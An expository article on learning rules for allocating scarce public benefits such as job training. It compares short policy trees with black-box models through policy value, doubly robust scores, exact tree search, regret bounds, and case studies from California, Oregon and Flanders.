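# Policy trees and black-box models for allocating public benefits: accuracy, interpretability and social acceptability

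## Allocation rules, decision trees and black boxes

Governments rarely have enough job training, subsidised housing or cash aid for everyone who could use it, so they must choose who gets it. An allocation rule is a function that takes a person's recorded characteristics and returns the benefit or programme that person gets. Public agencies can build such rules from data on past recipients. A policy tree is a short decision tree, a handful of yes-or-no questions that a clerk could apply by hand. Its designers choose the tree that gives the best average outcome among trees of that size. A black-box rule comes from a model too complex for a person to follow. It may choose recipients better, but researchers disagree about how much better, and about whether a public body should use a rule that its own staff cannot follow.

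### One office, too few places

An employment office might have 1,000 jobseekers and 100 places on a training course. The 100 places are a capacity constraint, a limit on how many places any allocation rule can give out. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, discuss a similar office that wants to learn from its daily records whom to send on which programme. Such an office can choose in several ways.

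The oldest way to allocate public benefits is to let caseworkers decide. Caseworkers notice things that records miss, but two of them may treat the same jobseeker differently, and their choices are not always good. *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2005) studies how Swiss caseworkers assigned unemployed people to programmes in 1998. The caseworkers' assignments led to about the same employment rate as random assignment would have, while statistical rules did substantially better, even when limited to the number of places available. The caseworkers may also have had goals other than employment.

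The office could instead fix eligibility categories, such as everyone over 50 or everyone out of work for a year. Categories are cheap and easy to check, but they tend to combine several purposes. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite research on American housing vouchers in which the priority groups reflected a loose mix of ideas about the deserving poor, local ties and health, and were not based on a stated housing outcome.

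A points score ranks people more finely. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) describes how Kentucky scored unemployment insurance claimants from 1 to 20 according to how long a model predicted they would stay on benefits. Offices called in claimants from the highest score down until places ran out, choosing at random among those tied at the last score. American states still use such scores. The Alabama Department of Workforce (2026), for example, has evaluated a major recalibration of its model that took effect in January 2023.

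Finally, the office can learn a rule from records of past jobseekers, the programmes they attended and their outcomes. It uses these records to estimate the individual effect, which is the difference a programme makes to the outcome of a person with given characteristics. A black-box rule might then give each person the programme with the highest predicted outcome. A policy tree would reduce the same evidence to a few questions, such as whether the person is under 25 and whether their last job ended more than a year ago. The tree's depth is the number of questions asked before a decision, and a full tree of depth 3 has eight end groups. Finding the best tree of a given depth is itself a search problem.

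### Policy value

To compare a caseworker's choices with a score, a tree or a black box, the office needs one yardstick that applies to all of them. The usual one is policy value, the average outcome the population would have if everyone followed a given rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, write it, for a single programme that a person either gets or does not get, as

W(G) = E[ Y₁ · 1{X ∈ G} + Y₀ · 1{X ∉ G} ]

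Here X stands for a person's characteristics and G for the set of characteristics that earn a place. Y₁ is the outcome the person would have with the programme and Y₀ the outcome without it. The term 1{X ∈ G} equals one for people inside the set and zero for everyone else, and E takes the average over the population. The same quantity also equals

W(G) = E[Y₀] + E[ τ(X) · 1{X ∈ G} ]

where τ(X) is the individual effect. The first term is how people would do if nobody got a place, and it is identical under every rule. So rules differ only in the effects they collect from the people they select. It follows that an office free to use any rule, and able to fill only 100 places, maximises policy value by ranking people on their individual effects and stopping at the hundredth.

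Manski (2005) notes in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response* that considering people's characteristics raises policy value only if the best programme differs from one kind of person to another. He adds that when the budget limits the number of places, the office can't decide each case in isolation, because whether one jobseeker gets a place depends on who else is in the queue.

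Before doing any statistics, the office has to make a political choice about which outcome policy value should measure. It could use months in work, earnings minus the cost of the course, or a measure that gives extra weight to gains by poor people.

### The neediest and the most helped

Suppose the office has one place left and two candidates, and knows exactly how many months each would work over the next two years.

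| | Months without training | Months with training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Bert | 10 | 16 | 6 |

An office gives the place to Ana if it serves the people in greatest need, and to Bert if it serves the people whom the programme helps most. The policy value is 7 months if the place stays empty, 7.5 if Ana trains and 10 if Bert does.

A model that correctly forecast Ana's 4 months and Bert's 10 would predict need perfectly but contain no information about benefit. Calling a rule "accurate" therefore means little without specifying what it is accurate about.

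Carla would work 20 months without the course and 21 with it. If the office ranks people by their predicted outcome after training, she comes first, although she needs help least and gains no more than Ana. Predicted outcomes are a sound basis for choosing between programmes for one person, because the person's starting point is the same under each programme, but not for choosing between people, whose starting points differ. In *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) reviewed 75 studies and found all three aims in use: helping the most vulnerable, seeking the best result afterwards, and seeking the largest gain. Only about a third of the studies considered ethical issues in choosing the aim.

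Employment services have long known about this conflict. Hasluck (2004), in *Targeting employment services*, described the British agency Jobcentre Plus as pursuing both need and impact, and warned that the two aims might conflict. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, combine them by adding up everyone's outcomes after applying a function that rises ever more slowly, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with little. In the example, if the office values months of work by their logarithm, Bert still wins, by 0.47 to 0.22. If it values y months at −1/y, which puts much more weight on the bottom, Ana wins, by 0.050 to 0.038. The office therefore has to state how much weight it gives to need relative to benefit.

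In practice, the poorest households may not be the ones that gain most from a benefit. Haushofer and colleagues studied 4,749 rural Kenyan households eligible for a cash grant. The charity running the programme had selected them with a simple proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from visible facts such as housing and assets. The researchers used machine learning to predict which half of the households was poorest and which half would gain most. Consumption per head was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the high-gain half, but the grant raised consumption 64% more in the high-gain half. Even a planner with fairly strong preferences for redistribution would have picked at least as many high-gain households as poor ones. On an index of food security, poorer households gained more, though the researchers attributed this to how the index treats large families.

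Kentucky's scores for jobseekers gave similar results. The state chose people with the longest expected spells on benefit, and Black and colleagues found no evidence that those people gained more than others. Claimants left the rolls around the time they learned that attendance was compulsory, rather than when they received training. *Evaluating Profiling as a Means of Allocating Government Services* (Berger, Black and Smith, 2000) concluded that the system did not advance efficiency but might advance equity. That is a respectable defence of the system if the state says that equity is its goal.

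### Predicting is not allocating

Liu and colleagues retell a parable about an umbrella. A person deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast of rain, because they already know an umbrella is useful in the rain and carrying it does not change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether it would help, and a forecast that the patient will get worse does not show that.

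Job training looks much more like the drug. A few social programmes are closer to the umbrella. Liu and colleagues suggest that cash to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles could be one of them, if the money works so well that differences between recipients hardly matter. The main task would then be to find the people about to lose their homes. We cannot assume that most programmes work that well.

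Past decisions also affect the records used to train a model. Suppose the office has always sent young people on the course, and the course works. Young people in the records will have found jobs quickly, so a model trained on this data will rate the young as low risk. An office that trusts the model will then give their places to others, and the forecast will no longer hold because it was based on young people who had taken the course.

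Estimating effects directly avoids these errors, but the estimates are noisy and nobody can check them for any individual. Each person either took the course or did not, so one of the two outcomes in the table above is always missing. Researchers must compare groups instead, ideally groups formed by lottery. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested selection by need against selection by estimated effect on five randomised trials, covering grants to very poor Indian families, a job-training programme, class sizes in Tennessee and two medical treatments. In most of the trials, people with worse prospects tended to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and in job training the relationship was flat. The class-size trial was the only one in which selection by estimated effect clearly beat selection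 by need.

They then simulated much better estimates by letting the selection use part of each person's actual outcome. Selection by effects now did better in all five trials. It usually kept its lead when the simulated planner gave more weight to people with poor prospects; the result typically reversed only when the planner valued a high-need person's welfare at least 4.5 times as much as a low-need person's. Sharma and Wilder attribute the difference between the two exercises to limited data, which seems right. A small office with a few hundred records may do as well with a good forecast of need as with a more ambitious method.

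### Readable, published, explained

Arguments about such rules often confuse interpretability, transparency and explanation. A rule is interpretable if a person can follow its whole working unaided. An agency is transparent if it discloses the rule, and how it was developed, to the people concerned. An explanation tells a person why a decision came out as it did. An agency can be transparent without using an interpretable rule, by publishing all the code of a model that nobody can follow. It can also use an interpretable four-question tree but keep it secret. In either case, it can send people letters giving the reasons for their decisions.

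*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition because its meaning varies by field. For tabular data, using few factors is often a good sign that a model is interpretable, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin uses "black box" for simple formulas that a company keeps secret as well as for models too complex to understand. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure won't make a very complex model understandable.

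Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the agency could use the simple model instead. If the two models agree in nine cases out of ten, the explanation misleads one person in ten. The simple model may even rely on different facts, such as race where the original used age and criminal record.

Acceptability also differs from acceptance. A rule is acceptable if someone can justify it to the people subject to it, and accepted if those people, or the bodies acting for them, tolerate it in practice. Claimants may tolerate an unjustifiable rule because they have never heard of it, or oppose a justifiable one. The developers of GRF, a software package for estimating individual effects, raise a concern about acceptability with the example of an applicant who loses a training place solely because an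 algorithm predicted too small a benefit. With a tree, the office could at least cite the person's age and neighbourhood. But an understandable reason can still be a bad one. Flemish researchers who built a tree for assigning the unemployed to training conceded that it might be unacceptable because it uses country of birth.

### Two literatures meet

The debate draws on both economics and computer science. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) asked how a planner with data from an experiment should assign people to programmes. Part of his answer gives a statistical reason, separate from readability, to favour simple rules. Splitting people into finer groups leaves fewer people in each, so the planner may choose the wrong programme by chance. The planner can be sure that using more traits is the safer choice only when the sample is large enough. Kitagawa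 and Tetenov started from the legal, ethical, political and capacity limits on a government and looked for the rule within them that had the highest estimated policy value. Policy trees developed directly from this approach.

Rudin, a machine learning researcher, disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin argues that when data consist of meaningful variables, complex and simple methods often perform about equally. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors.

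Those forecasting results do not automatically carry over to allocation, which depends on an effect that nobody observes. Kitagawa and Tetenov found a gap between simple and flexible rules in data from a large American trial of job training. They estimated that training everyone raised earnings over 30 months by $1,157 per person compared with training no one. The best rule with one cut-off on schooling and one on previous earnings, equivalent to a tree of depth 2, raised them by $1,277. A flexible statistical rule using the same two variables raised them by $1,867, but it divided the population into irregular groups that Kitagawa and Tetenov thought would be hard to implement where policy requires clear rules. Its advantage is probably overstated, because they used the same trial data to choose the rule and estimate its gain.

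Researchers often summarise such a gap as the gain retained, which is the share of the black-box rule's improvement over a baseline that a tree also achieves. The two-question rule retains 68% of the flexible rule's gain when the baseline is training no one, and 17% when the baseline is training everyone.

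## How a policy tree is learned from data

An office's records show each jobseeker's outcome only under the assignment they received, so analysts learn a policy tree in two stages. First, they give each person in the records a score for each programme, estimating how that person would have done on it. Then they search all trees of the chosen depth for the one whose assignments have the highest total score. Athey and Wager (2021) developed the standard version for a single programme in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) extended it to offices that choose among several in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*.

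### Scoring each person

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the weaknesses of two simple ways to fill in the missing outcomes. The first is to fit a model that predicts each person's outcome under every programme. If the model is wrong, its errors carry over to the rule. The second uses only the observed outcomes of people who happened to receive the programme the rule would give them, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to receive it. For example, a trainee who had a one-in-four chance of a place counts as four people. This method needs good estimates of those chances, and its results vary widely when some of the chances are small.

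The doubly robust score combines the two. For person i and programme a it is

Γᵢ(a) = μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = a} · (Yᵢ − μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ)) / êₐ(Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the person's characteristics, Aᵢ is the programme they took and Yᵢ is their outcome. μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ) is the predicted outcome under programme a, and êₐ(Xᵢ) is the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics takes programme a. 1{Aᵢ = a} equals one if the person took programme a and zero otherwise. So the score is a prediction plus a correction that applies only to the programme whose result the office saw.

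Suppose Dora took the course, and people like her had a one in four chance of doing so. The model predicted that she would work 10 months with training and 8 without, and she worked 12. Her score for training is 10 + (12 − 10)/0.25 = 18 and her score without training is 8, so training appears to have gained her 10 months. That figure is not credible for Dora herself, because the scores are useful only when added up over groups. For every trainee like her, about three similar people did not train, and their training scores are just the model's predictions, so the average over the whole group is sensible.

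The score tolerates an error in one of its two models because the two errors multiply. Among people with the same characteristics, the average score for programme a works out at

μₐ + (μ̂ₐ − μₐ) · (1 − eₐ/êₐ)

where the symbols without hats are the true values. If the predictions are right, the first bracket is zero. If the probabilities are right, the second is zero. In either case the average score is correct. If both models are somewhat wrong, the remaining error is usually small. A model that predicts 2 months too many, together with a true probability of 0.25 that the analyst puts at 0.20, gives an average score that is only half a month too low.

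This protection fails if caseworkers gave places to people who seemed keen and keenness is not in the file, because both models use the same recorded characteristics. Jo and colleagues note that an office cannot check for this in practice. The method also requires that every kind of person had some chance of getting each programme, since otherwise the data has no examples of some kinds of people in some programmes.

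Analysts also use cross-fitting. They divide the records into, say, five parts and score the people in each part with models fitted to the other four, so that chance variation in a person's outcome does not influence their own prediction.

The two models can be as complex as the analyst likes. Athey and Wager used random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. The finished policy tree is interpretable, but few people could follow how the analysts arrived at it. An agency that publishes only the tree therefore leaves out much of how the rule was made.

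### Searching for the best tree

In an example with eight jobseekers and one training course, subtracting each person's score without training from their score with training gives one number per person, in months of work.

| Age | 22 | 25 | 27 | 31 | 34 | 38 | 45 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for training | −1 | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 | −1 | +4 | +1 |

Training everyone gives 7 months in total. A tree of depth 1 can split people once by age, and there are seven possible cutoffs. For each cutoff, the search adds up the scores in each of the two groups and assigns training to a group only if its total is positive.

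| Cut at age | Total of the younger side | Total of the older side | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| 27 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 31 | −2 | 9 | **9** |
| 34 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 38 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 45 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 52 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The best tree trains everyone aged 31 and over, for a total gain of 9 months. A black-box rule that trained each person with a positive score would gain 11 months, so the tree achieves 82% of the black box's total. But training everyone would gain 7 months. Compared with that, the black box adds 4 months and the tree adds 2, so the tree retains only 50% of the black box's improvement over training everyone.

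The 11 is also too high, because individual scores contain noise, as Dora's did, and a rule that selects people with positive scores tends to select those whose scores are high by luck. Suppose the course really helps all eight people equally, by seven-eighths of a month each, and their scores differ only by chance. Training the five people with positive scores would then yield about 4.4 months, compared with 7 for training everyone. The tree also trains five people, so it too would yield about 4.4 months rather than 9. A real black-box rule would normally use the effect that a model predicts for people with similar characteristics, which removes much but not all of this noise. A tree of depth 3 could give each of the eight jobseekers their own end group, and would then reproduce the 11 exactly, including the part due to luck.

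Analysts should measure a rule's value on people whose records they did not use to learn it. GRF's developers make this point with a simulated example of 15,000 people, in which a programme helps anyone whose first two characteristics add up to less than zero. On a chart of those two characteristics, a diagonal line separates those who gain from those who lose. A tree that compares one characteristic at a time with a cut-off can only approximate that line with steps. The best tree of depth 2 does this tolerably, but one of its four end groups is small, and the average outcomes estimated for that group are three to five times as uncertain as those for the others. The online tutorial *Policy Learning I* therefore recommends setting a minimum size for end groups.

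Deeper trees need a search that looks ahead. Most software for ordinary decision trees is greedy, meaning that it picks the best first question as if no other would follow, then the best question for each resulting group, and never goes back. This can fail badly if, for example, training helps young people without a diploma and older people with one, and harms everyone else by the same amount. Asking only about age or only about the diploma gains nothing, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing either question, even though the two together sort everyone correctly.

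The exact method relies on the first question splitting the problem into two independent ones. If the office first asks whether someone is under 30, the best tree for the under-30s does not depend on what happens to the rest. The search tries every possible first question, finds the best shallower tree for each side in the same way, adds the two totals and keeps the tree with the highest total. At the bottom of the tree, it gives each group the programme with the largest sum of scores. The result is the best possible tree of that depth for those scores.

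Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with ten characteristics, three programmes and a lot of noise. They measured how far each learned tree's average outcome fell short of that of the best possible tree with two levels of questions. With 2,500 people and doubly robust scores, the shortfall was 0.04 for exact search, 0.19 for greedy search and 0.87 for random assignment. Greedy search chose the wrong first question even with 10,000 noise-free records. Exact search had a shortfall of 0.22 when it used weighted outcomes without predictions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the variability of the weights, but the shortfall was 0.21 with 1,000 people and hardly changed as data were added, which looks more like a persistent error. The cause may be that they estimated the probabilities of receiving each programme with a smooth logistic model, although the true probabilities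 changed abruptly from one region to another. The outcome predictions in the doubly robust score are meant to compensate for this kind of error.

### Why depth is expensive

With 1,000 people and ten characteristics that take many values, a tree has about 10,000 possible first questions. For each one, the search has to solve the whole problem again one level down, so each extra level can multiply the work by several thousand. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard package, policytree, took 0.9 seconds at depth 2 and an hour and a half at depth 3 on a problem of this size with three programmes. With 2,000 people, depth 3 took twelve hours. Characteristics with only two values take much less time, because each allows only one question. A depth-3 tree for 10,000 people with ten such characteristics took ten seconds.

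One remedy is to try only every tenth cut. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation with 2,500 people, this raised the shortfall only from 0.0393 to 0.0399, but the tree is no longer certain to be the best. Cussens and colleagues kept the search exact and avoided unnecessary work, mainly in two ways. First, their program uses a bound to skip cuts that cannot beat the best total found so far. In the example of the eight jobseekers, the search has already found a total of 9 months by the time it reaches the cut at 38, which gives 7. Moving the cut to 45 changes the side of only the 38-year-old, whose scores with and without training differ by one month. The new total therefore cannot exceed 8, so the search can skip the cut at 45. Second, the program stores the problems it has solved. People under 30 with a diploma form the same group whichever question comes first, so the program works out their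 best tree once and looks it up afterwards.

The twelve-hour problem then took 14 minutes. With 10,000 people and 60 yes-or-no characteristics, the time at depth 3 fell roughly 450-fold, from 41 minutes to about five seconds. The trees scored exactly as well as before in every simulation. The new program's advantage over the every-tenth-cut shortcut was smaller, but at depth 2 with 100,000 people, 30 characteristics and 20 programmes, about the scale of a national employment service, it took 12 hours and the shortcut took 44 hours. In *policytree*, Sverdrup, Kanodia and colleagues (2026) still describe their package's shallow trees as "globally optimal (or nearly so)". Depth 3 is now practical for most offices, and even deeper trees are possible when the characteristics are simple. Faster computers do not help determine whether the records contain enough information to justify a deeper tree,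 which is a statistical question.

### Limited places and long lists

The search described so far assumes that there is a place for everyone who would gain from one. When places are limited, Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024), in *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, subtract a penalty from every score for the scarce programme and raise the penalty until the tree assigns no more people to the programme than there are places.

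Subtracting a fixed penalty for each place used is simple, but it can leave places unfilled. Suppose the office has four places for the eight jobseekers and may ask one question. At any penalty below 1.33 months per place, the best tree trains the five people aged 31 and over, which is one too many. Above that, it trains only the two people aged 45 and over, who gain 5 months between them. Training the four people aged 34 and over would gain 6, but no penalty leads to that tree. This happens because a tree gives or denies places to whole groups, whereas a ranking can stop at any person. An office could choose the tree that trains five people and draw lots among them, much as Kentucky did among claimants with tied scores. Jo and colleagues instead write the budget into the search as a fixed limit, which avoids the problem but requires slower general-purpose optimisation software.

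Bodory and colleagues tried their method on a lottery that Oregon held in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. They aimed to raise the share of people who saw a primary care doctor within a year. With no limit on places, the tree assigned insurance to everyone, and the estimated share rose from 51.7% to 55.0%. With places for about half the applicants, a tree of depth 2 gave 52.9%, depth 3 gave 53.5% and depth 4 added almost nothing. The depth-2 tree assigned insurance to people aged 37 to 51, and to those older than 51 who lived in a metropolitan area. This covered only 46% of the sample, although there were places for about 50%. The researchers also built a depth-4 tree with less computation by learning the best depth-3 tree and then adding the best single question within each end group, and it performed as well as the exact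 depth-4 tree.

Characteristics such as occupation, region or country of birth have no natural order, so a tree cannot split them at a cut-off. The usual solution is to turn each value into its own yes-or-no characteristic, but a shallow tree then uses a whole question to separate one region from all the others. Bodory and colleagues let several values fall on each side of a split. Ten regions can form two groups in 511 ways, and a standard shortcut is to sort the regions by their average result and then choose a cut-off in the sorted list. Grouping values gives better trees for the same depth, but the trees are harder to read. An applicant asked "Do you live in one of these six regions?" may reasonably wonder what the six have in common.

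### What the guarantee promises

The main theoretical support for this method is a limit on what statisticians call regret. This is the difference in policy value between the tree that the analyst learned and the best tree of the same depth, which the analyst would have found with unlimited data. In the usual case, Athey and Wager's theorem for large samples is

average regret ≤ 60 · √(V · S / n)

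where n is the number of people in the records and S measures how much the scores vary. V measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of people whom some rule in the class could sort in every possible way. For trees, V roughly doubles with each extra level of questions and grows only slowly with the number of characteristics.

The upper bound on regret halves when the office has four times as many records. One more level of questions raises the bound by about 40%, and the office needs about twice as many records to bring it back down. The result holds even when the errors of both models behind the scores shrink more slowly than the bound, because those errors are multiplied together and their product shrinks faster than either one. Athey and Wager also showed that no other method can guarantee a faster rate. Zhou and colleagues proved a similar bound for several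 programmes. It holds with high probability and also rises with depth. Both results assume that the records include everything that influenced who got a place, and that the search is exact.

An office can use the formula to see that the method is sound and how quickly it improves, but not to judge how good its own tree is. With 10,000 records, a V of 5 and scores that typically vary by 10 months, the formula allows an average regret of up to 13 months, which is too large to be reassuring.

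*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) emphasises that such a guarantee describes the procedure's average performance over all the samples that the office might have drawn. The one tree learned from the office's actual sample may do worse. The standard theory also assumes that the people whom the rule will sort resemble those in the records, which may not be true after a recession or a change in the benefit rules. Regret compares trees only with other trees, so a tree with almost no regret can still perform much worse than a black-box rule.

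### California's GAIN programme

Athey and Wager tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that offered welfare recipients education and help finding work. Between 1988 and 1993, researchers randomly chose which registrants could join at once and which had to wait. The data cover 19,170 people in four counties and include 28 characteristics of each person and their average quarterly income over the next nine years.

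Each county had run its own lottery, admitting between 50% and 86% of entrants, and incomes also differed between counties. Athey and Wager pooled the counties and left out which one each person came from, to imitate an office with incomplete records. A simple comparison of participants with non-participants put the programme's effect at $208 a quarter, while the average doubly robust score put it at $141. Using each county's true admission rate gave $146. The doubly robust score had removed nearly all the distortion without data on county, but only because the 28 characteristics contained enough information about it.

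They then subtracted a cost of $140 a quarter for each place, roughly the average benefit, so a rule could gain only by choosing the right people. The scores used race, ethnicity, age and sex, but the trees did not. The table shows each rule's estimated improvement over random assignment, in dollars a quarter, calculated once with admission probabilities estimated from the data and once with the true county rates. They evaluated each rule on people whose data had not been used to learn it.

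| Rule | Estimated probabilities | True county rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (forest's predicted effect above cost) | 77 | 63 |
| Tree of depth 1, weighted outcomes only | 65 | 48 |
| Tree of depth 2, weighted outcomes only | 43 | 29 |
| Tree of depth 1, doubly robust scores | 68 | 50 |
| Tree of depth 2, doubly robust scores | 91 | 80 |

The depth-2 tree with doubly robust scores did best, ahead even of the black box, but the standard errors of $26 to $28 are too large to tell which of the two is better. With weighted outcomes alone, the second level of questions made the tree worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise. By Athey and Wager's formula, the measure is the difference between following a rule and doing its exact opposite, so the gain over tossing a coin for each person is half as large. Athey and Wager repeated the learning ten times, each time holding back a tenth of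 the people, so the $91 is an average for the procedure and not the value of any one tree. They note that an office wanting to evaluate one particular tree should set aside a single test sample.

### When a small change moves a cut

Statisticians have long known that trees are unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can change a split and everything below it. For the eight jobseekers, the cut at 31 gives 9 months and the cut at 25 gives 8. If the 27-year-old's score were −0.5 instead of −2, the cut at 25 would give 9.5 and become the best. Suppose the 27-year-old took the course and had a one-in-four chance of doing so. The correction in the score multiplies any change in their outcome by four, so a job that lasted eleven days longer would be enough to raise the score this much. A 28-year-old who applied the following year would then get a place instead of a refusal.

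Two trees tie at depth 2, each giving 10 months. One assigns training to people aged 31 to 37 and those aged 45 and over. The other assigns it to 25- and 26-year-olds and everyone aged 31 and over. They differ over the 25-year-old and the 38-year-old, who get training only under the second tree.

Two trees with almost the same policy value can give different reasons and select different people. The regret guarantee does not prevent this, because it covers only the value. This is a serious weakness if an office chooses a tree so that it can tell applicants why they were refused, since a slightly different set of past jobseekers might have produced a different rule. The office can measure this instability by drawing new samples from its own records, learning a tree from each one and counting how often the same questions recur. The usual remedy is to average hundreds of trees, but the resulting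 random forest is a black box.

### Learning a tree or simplifying a black box

An office that simplifies an existing black-box rule by choosing the short tree that agrees with it most often can overlook differences in policy value. Agreement counts every person equally, whereas policy value depends on how much each decision matters. Among the eight jobseekers, the black-box rule assigns training to those aged 25, 31, 34, 45 and 52. A tree that trains everyone aged 31 and over and a tree that trains everyone aged 25 and over each agree with it on six of the eight people, but the first is worth 9 months and the second 8.

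*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2024) makes the general argument for rules short enough to state in one sentence. Direct learning picks the most valuable rule of that kind, so a simplified copy of the black box can at best equal it. In a retailer's experiment with 176,961 households, a random selection of which received a $10 discount by post, learning the rule directly earned more than simplifying the finished model. The best one-sentence rule earned 22 cents per customer (7%) less than the best black box, and 16% more than sending the discount to everyone. These figures are profits on discounts, and the results for job training could differ.

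Sometimes an office can only simplify an existing model into a tree, for instance when a supplier owns the model and the office has only its recommendations. If the office then uses the tree as its actual rule, it avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that differ from the decisions they describe, but it gives up some policy value.

Bodory and colleagues' method lies between the two approaches. They search directly for the most valuable tree, but they use a forest's predicted outcomes without correcting them for what actually happened to each person. These predictions are less noisy than doubly robust scores, so the tree is likely to be more stable, but any systematic error in the forest carries over into the tree. This trade-off may be sensible with a few thousand records and small effects, but noise is less of a problem in a large sample, so the case for keeping the correction is stronger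 there.

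## How much is lost by using a tree

How much a government loses by using a tree depends on how much the effects of real programmes vary from person to person. Simulations on invented data can test whether a search finds the best tree, but they cannot measure this loss. The fullest worked example comes from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, where researchers compared short trees with several black-box rules for filling training places.

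### Three programmes in Flanders

*Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2020) uses records from VDAB, the Flemish public employment service, where Bollens worked. It covers people aged 21 to 55 who began claiming unemployment benefit after losing a job between December 2014 and June 2016. Within nine months, 1,305 of them had started short vocational training (just under four months on average), 1,220 had started long vocational training (about seven months), and 1,115 had started orientation training, a course of about a month that helps people choose an occupation. Nearly half of the orientation group entered another programme within three months. The comparison group was about 60,000 people who had started no programme. Cockx and colleagues gave each of them a predicted start date and removed anyone who had left unemployment by then, because the group would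 otherwise have included many people who found work too quickly to need a course.

Places were not assigned at random, so the comparison is fair only if the records contain everything that influenced both who joined a programme and who found work. The records cover 54 characteristics, including language skills, preferred occupation, sickness and work history, but not past earnings. As a check, the researchers estimated each programme's effect on an earlier spell of unemployment, before anyone had taken part, which should be zero. The estimates were close to zero for these three programmes. Similar tests raised doubts about intensive counselling, so the researchers left it out.

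They then estimated each person's outcome under every programme with a modified causal forest, a random forest that favours splits that reduce differences between participants and non-participants. Over the 30 months after a programme began, short training increased time in work by 3.4 months on average and long training by 1.0, but orientation training reduced it by 1.4 months. People look for work less while they are on a programme, and it took 17 months before those who had started orientation training were more likely to be in work than they would have been without it.

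The effects varied widely around these averages. Short training added 5.8 months of work for people born outside Belgium and 2.1 for those born there, and it helped people who spoke no Dutch the most. Recent immigrants give up less work by spending a few months on a course, because they are less likely to find a job in that time. However, immigrants still gained more in the last nine months of the follow-up, long after the courses had ended.

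VDAB's caseworkers did not exploit these differences. People gained no more from the programme they had joined than other jobseekers would have. Allocating the same places by lottery would have led to the same 16.1 months of work per person. The agency judged caseworkers by placement rates, with targets such as having 70% of participants in work within six months. A caseworker can meet that target by choosing people like Carla in the earlier example, who would do well without the course.

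### The Flemish tree

Cockx and colleagues looked for the rule that most increased months in work and reduced months in unemployment, weighting both equally, without exceeding the number of places VDAB had on any programme. Their tree of depth 3 is shown below.

| Age | Country of birth | Last question | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.2 or under | Any | None | No programme |
| Over 28.2 | Eastern EU | Worked in Belgium for nine months or less in the last two years | Short vocational training |
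| Over 28.2 | Eastern EU | Worked in Belgium for more than nine months in the last two years | Long vocational training |
| Over 28.2 | Anywhere else, including Belgium | Speaks no Dutch | Orientation training |
| Over 28.2 | Anywhere else, including Belgium | Speaks at least some Dutch | No programme |

The tree has five end groups instead of eight because all the younger jobseekers get the same recommendation. It assigns orientation training to people who speak no Dutch. Although the programme reduces employment on average, its estimated effect for this group was slightly positive, but not distinguishable from zero.

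The rule is short enough that anyone can see whom it favours. About seven in ten of the actual participants were born in Belgium. Under the tree, a person born in Belgium would get a place only if they were over 28 and spoke no Dutch, so almost all of those participants would not have got one. The researchers concede that using country of birth and language may be legally or politically unacceptable.

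They also learned a tree of depth 4, which is harder to make sense of. It raises the age cut-off to 34.9 and adds questions about education, and the researchers could not see why education should lead one group to long training and another to a different programme. One end group gets long training partly because its members became unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data. No future jobseeker can meet that condition, so a caseworker could not use this part of the rule. The search probably found a chance pattern, or something peculiar to that month. A reader of the tree can spot this problem quickly, but the forest behind the black-box rules also used the month of entry and could contain similar patterns that nobody would notice.

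### Seventy per cent of what?

The best black-box rule in the study started from the actual allocation and swapped two people's assignments whenever this improved the total, until no such swap remained. The people whose assignment changed spent 19.3% more time in work and 8.0% less time unemployed, compared with 15.0% and 4.2% under the depth-3 tree. The tree therefore retained 78% of the black box's gain in employment but only 52% of its reduction in unemployment. The researchers put the overall gain retained at about 70%, which comes from adding the two percentages for each rule and comparing the sums (19.2 against 27.3). The same calculation gives 78% for the depth-4 tree.

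A cruder black-box rule, which gave priority to the people with the largest estimated gains, achieved 13.6% and 6.3%. By the same measure, that is 73% of the best rule's gain, about as much as the depth-3 tree and less than the depth-4 tree. A black box can do worse than a tree if it lacks a good method for rationing the places.

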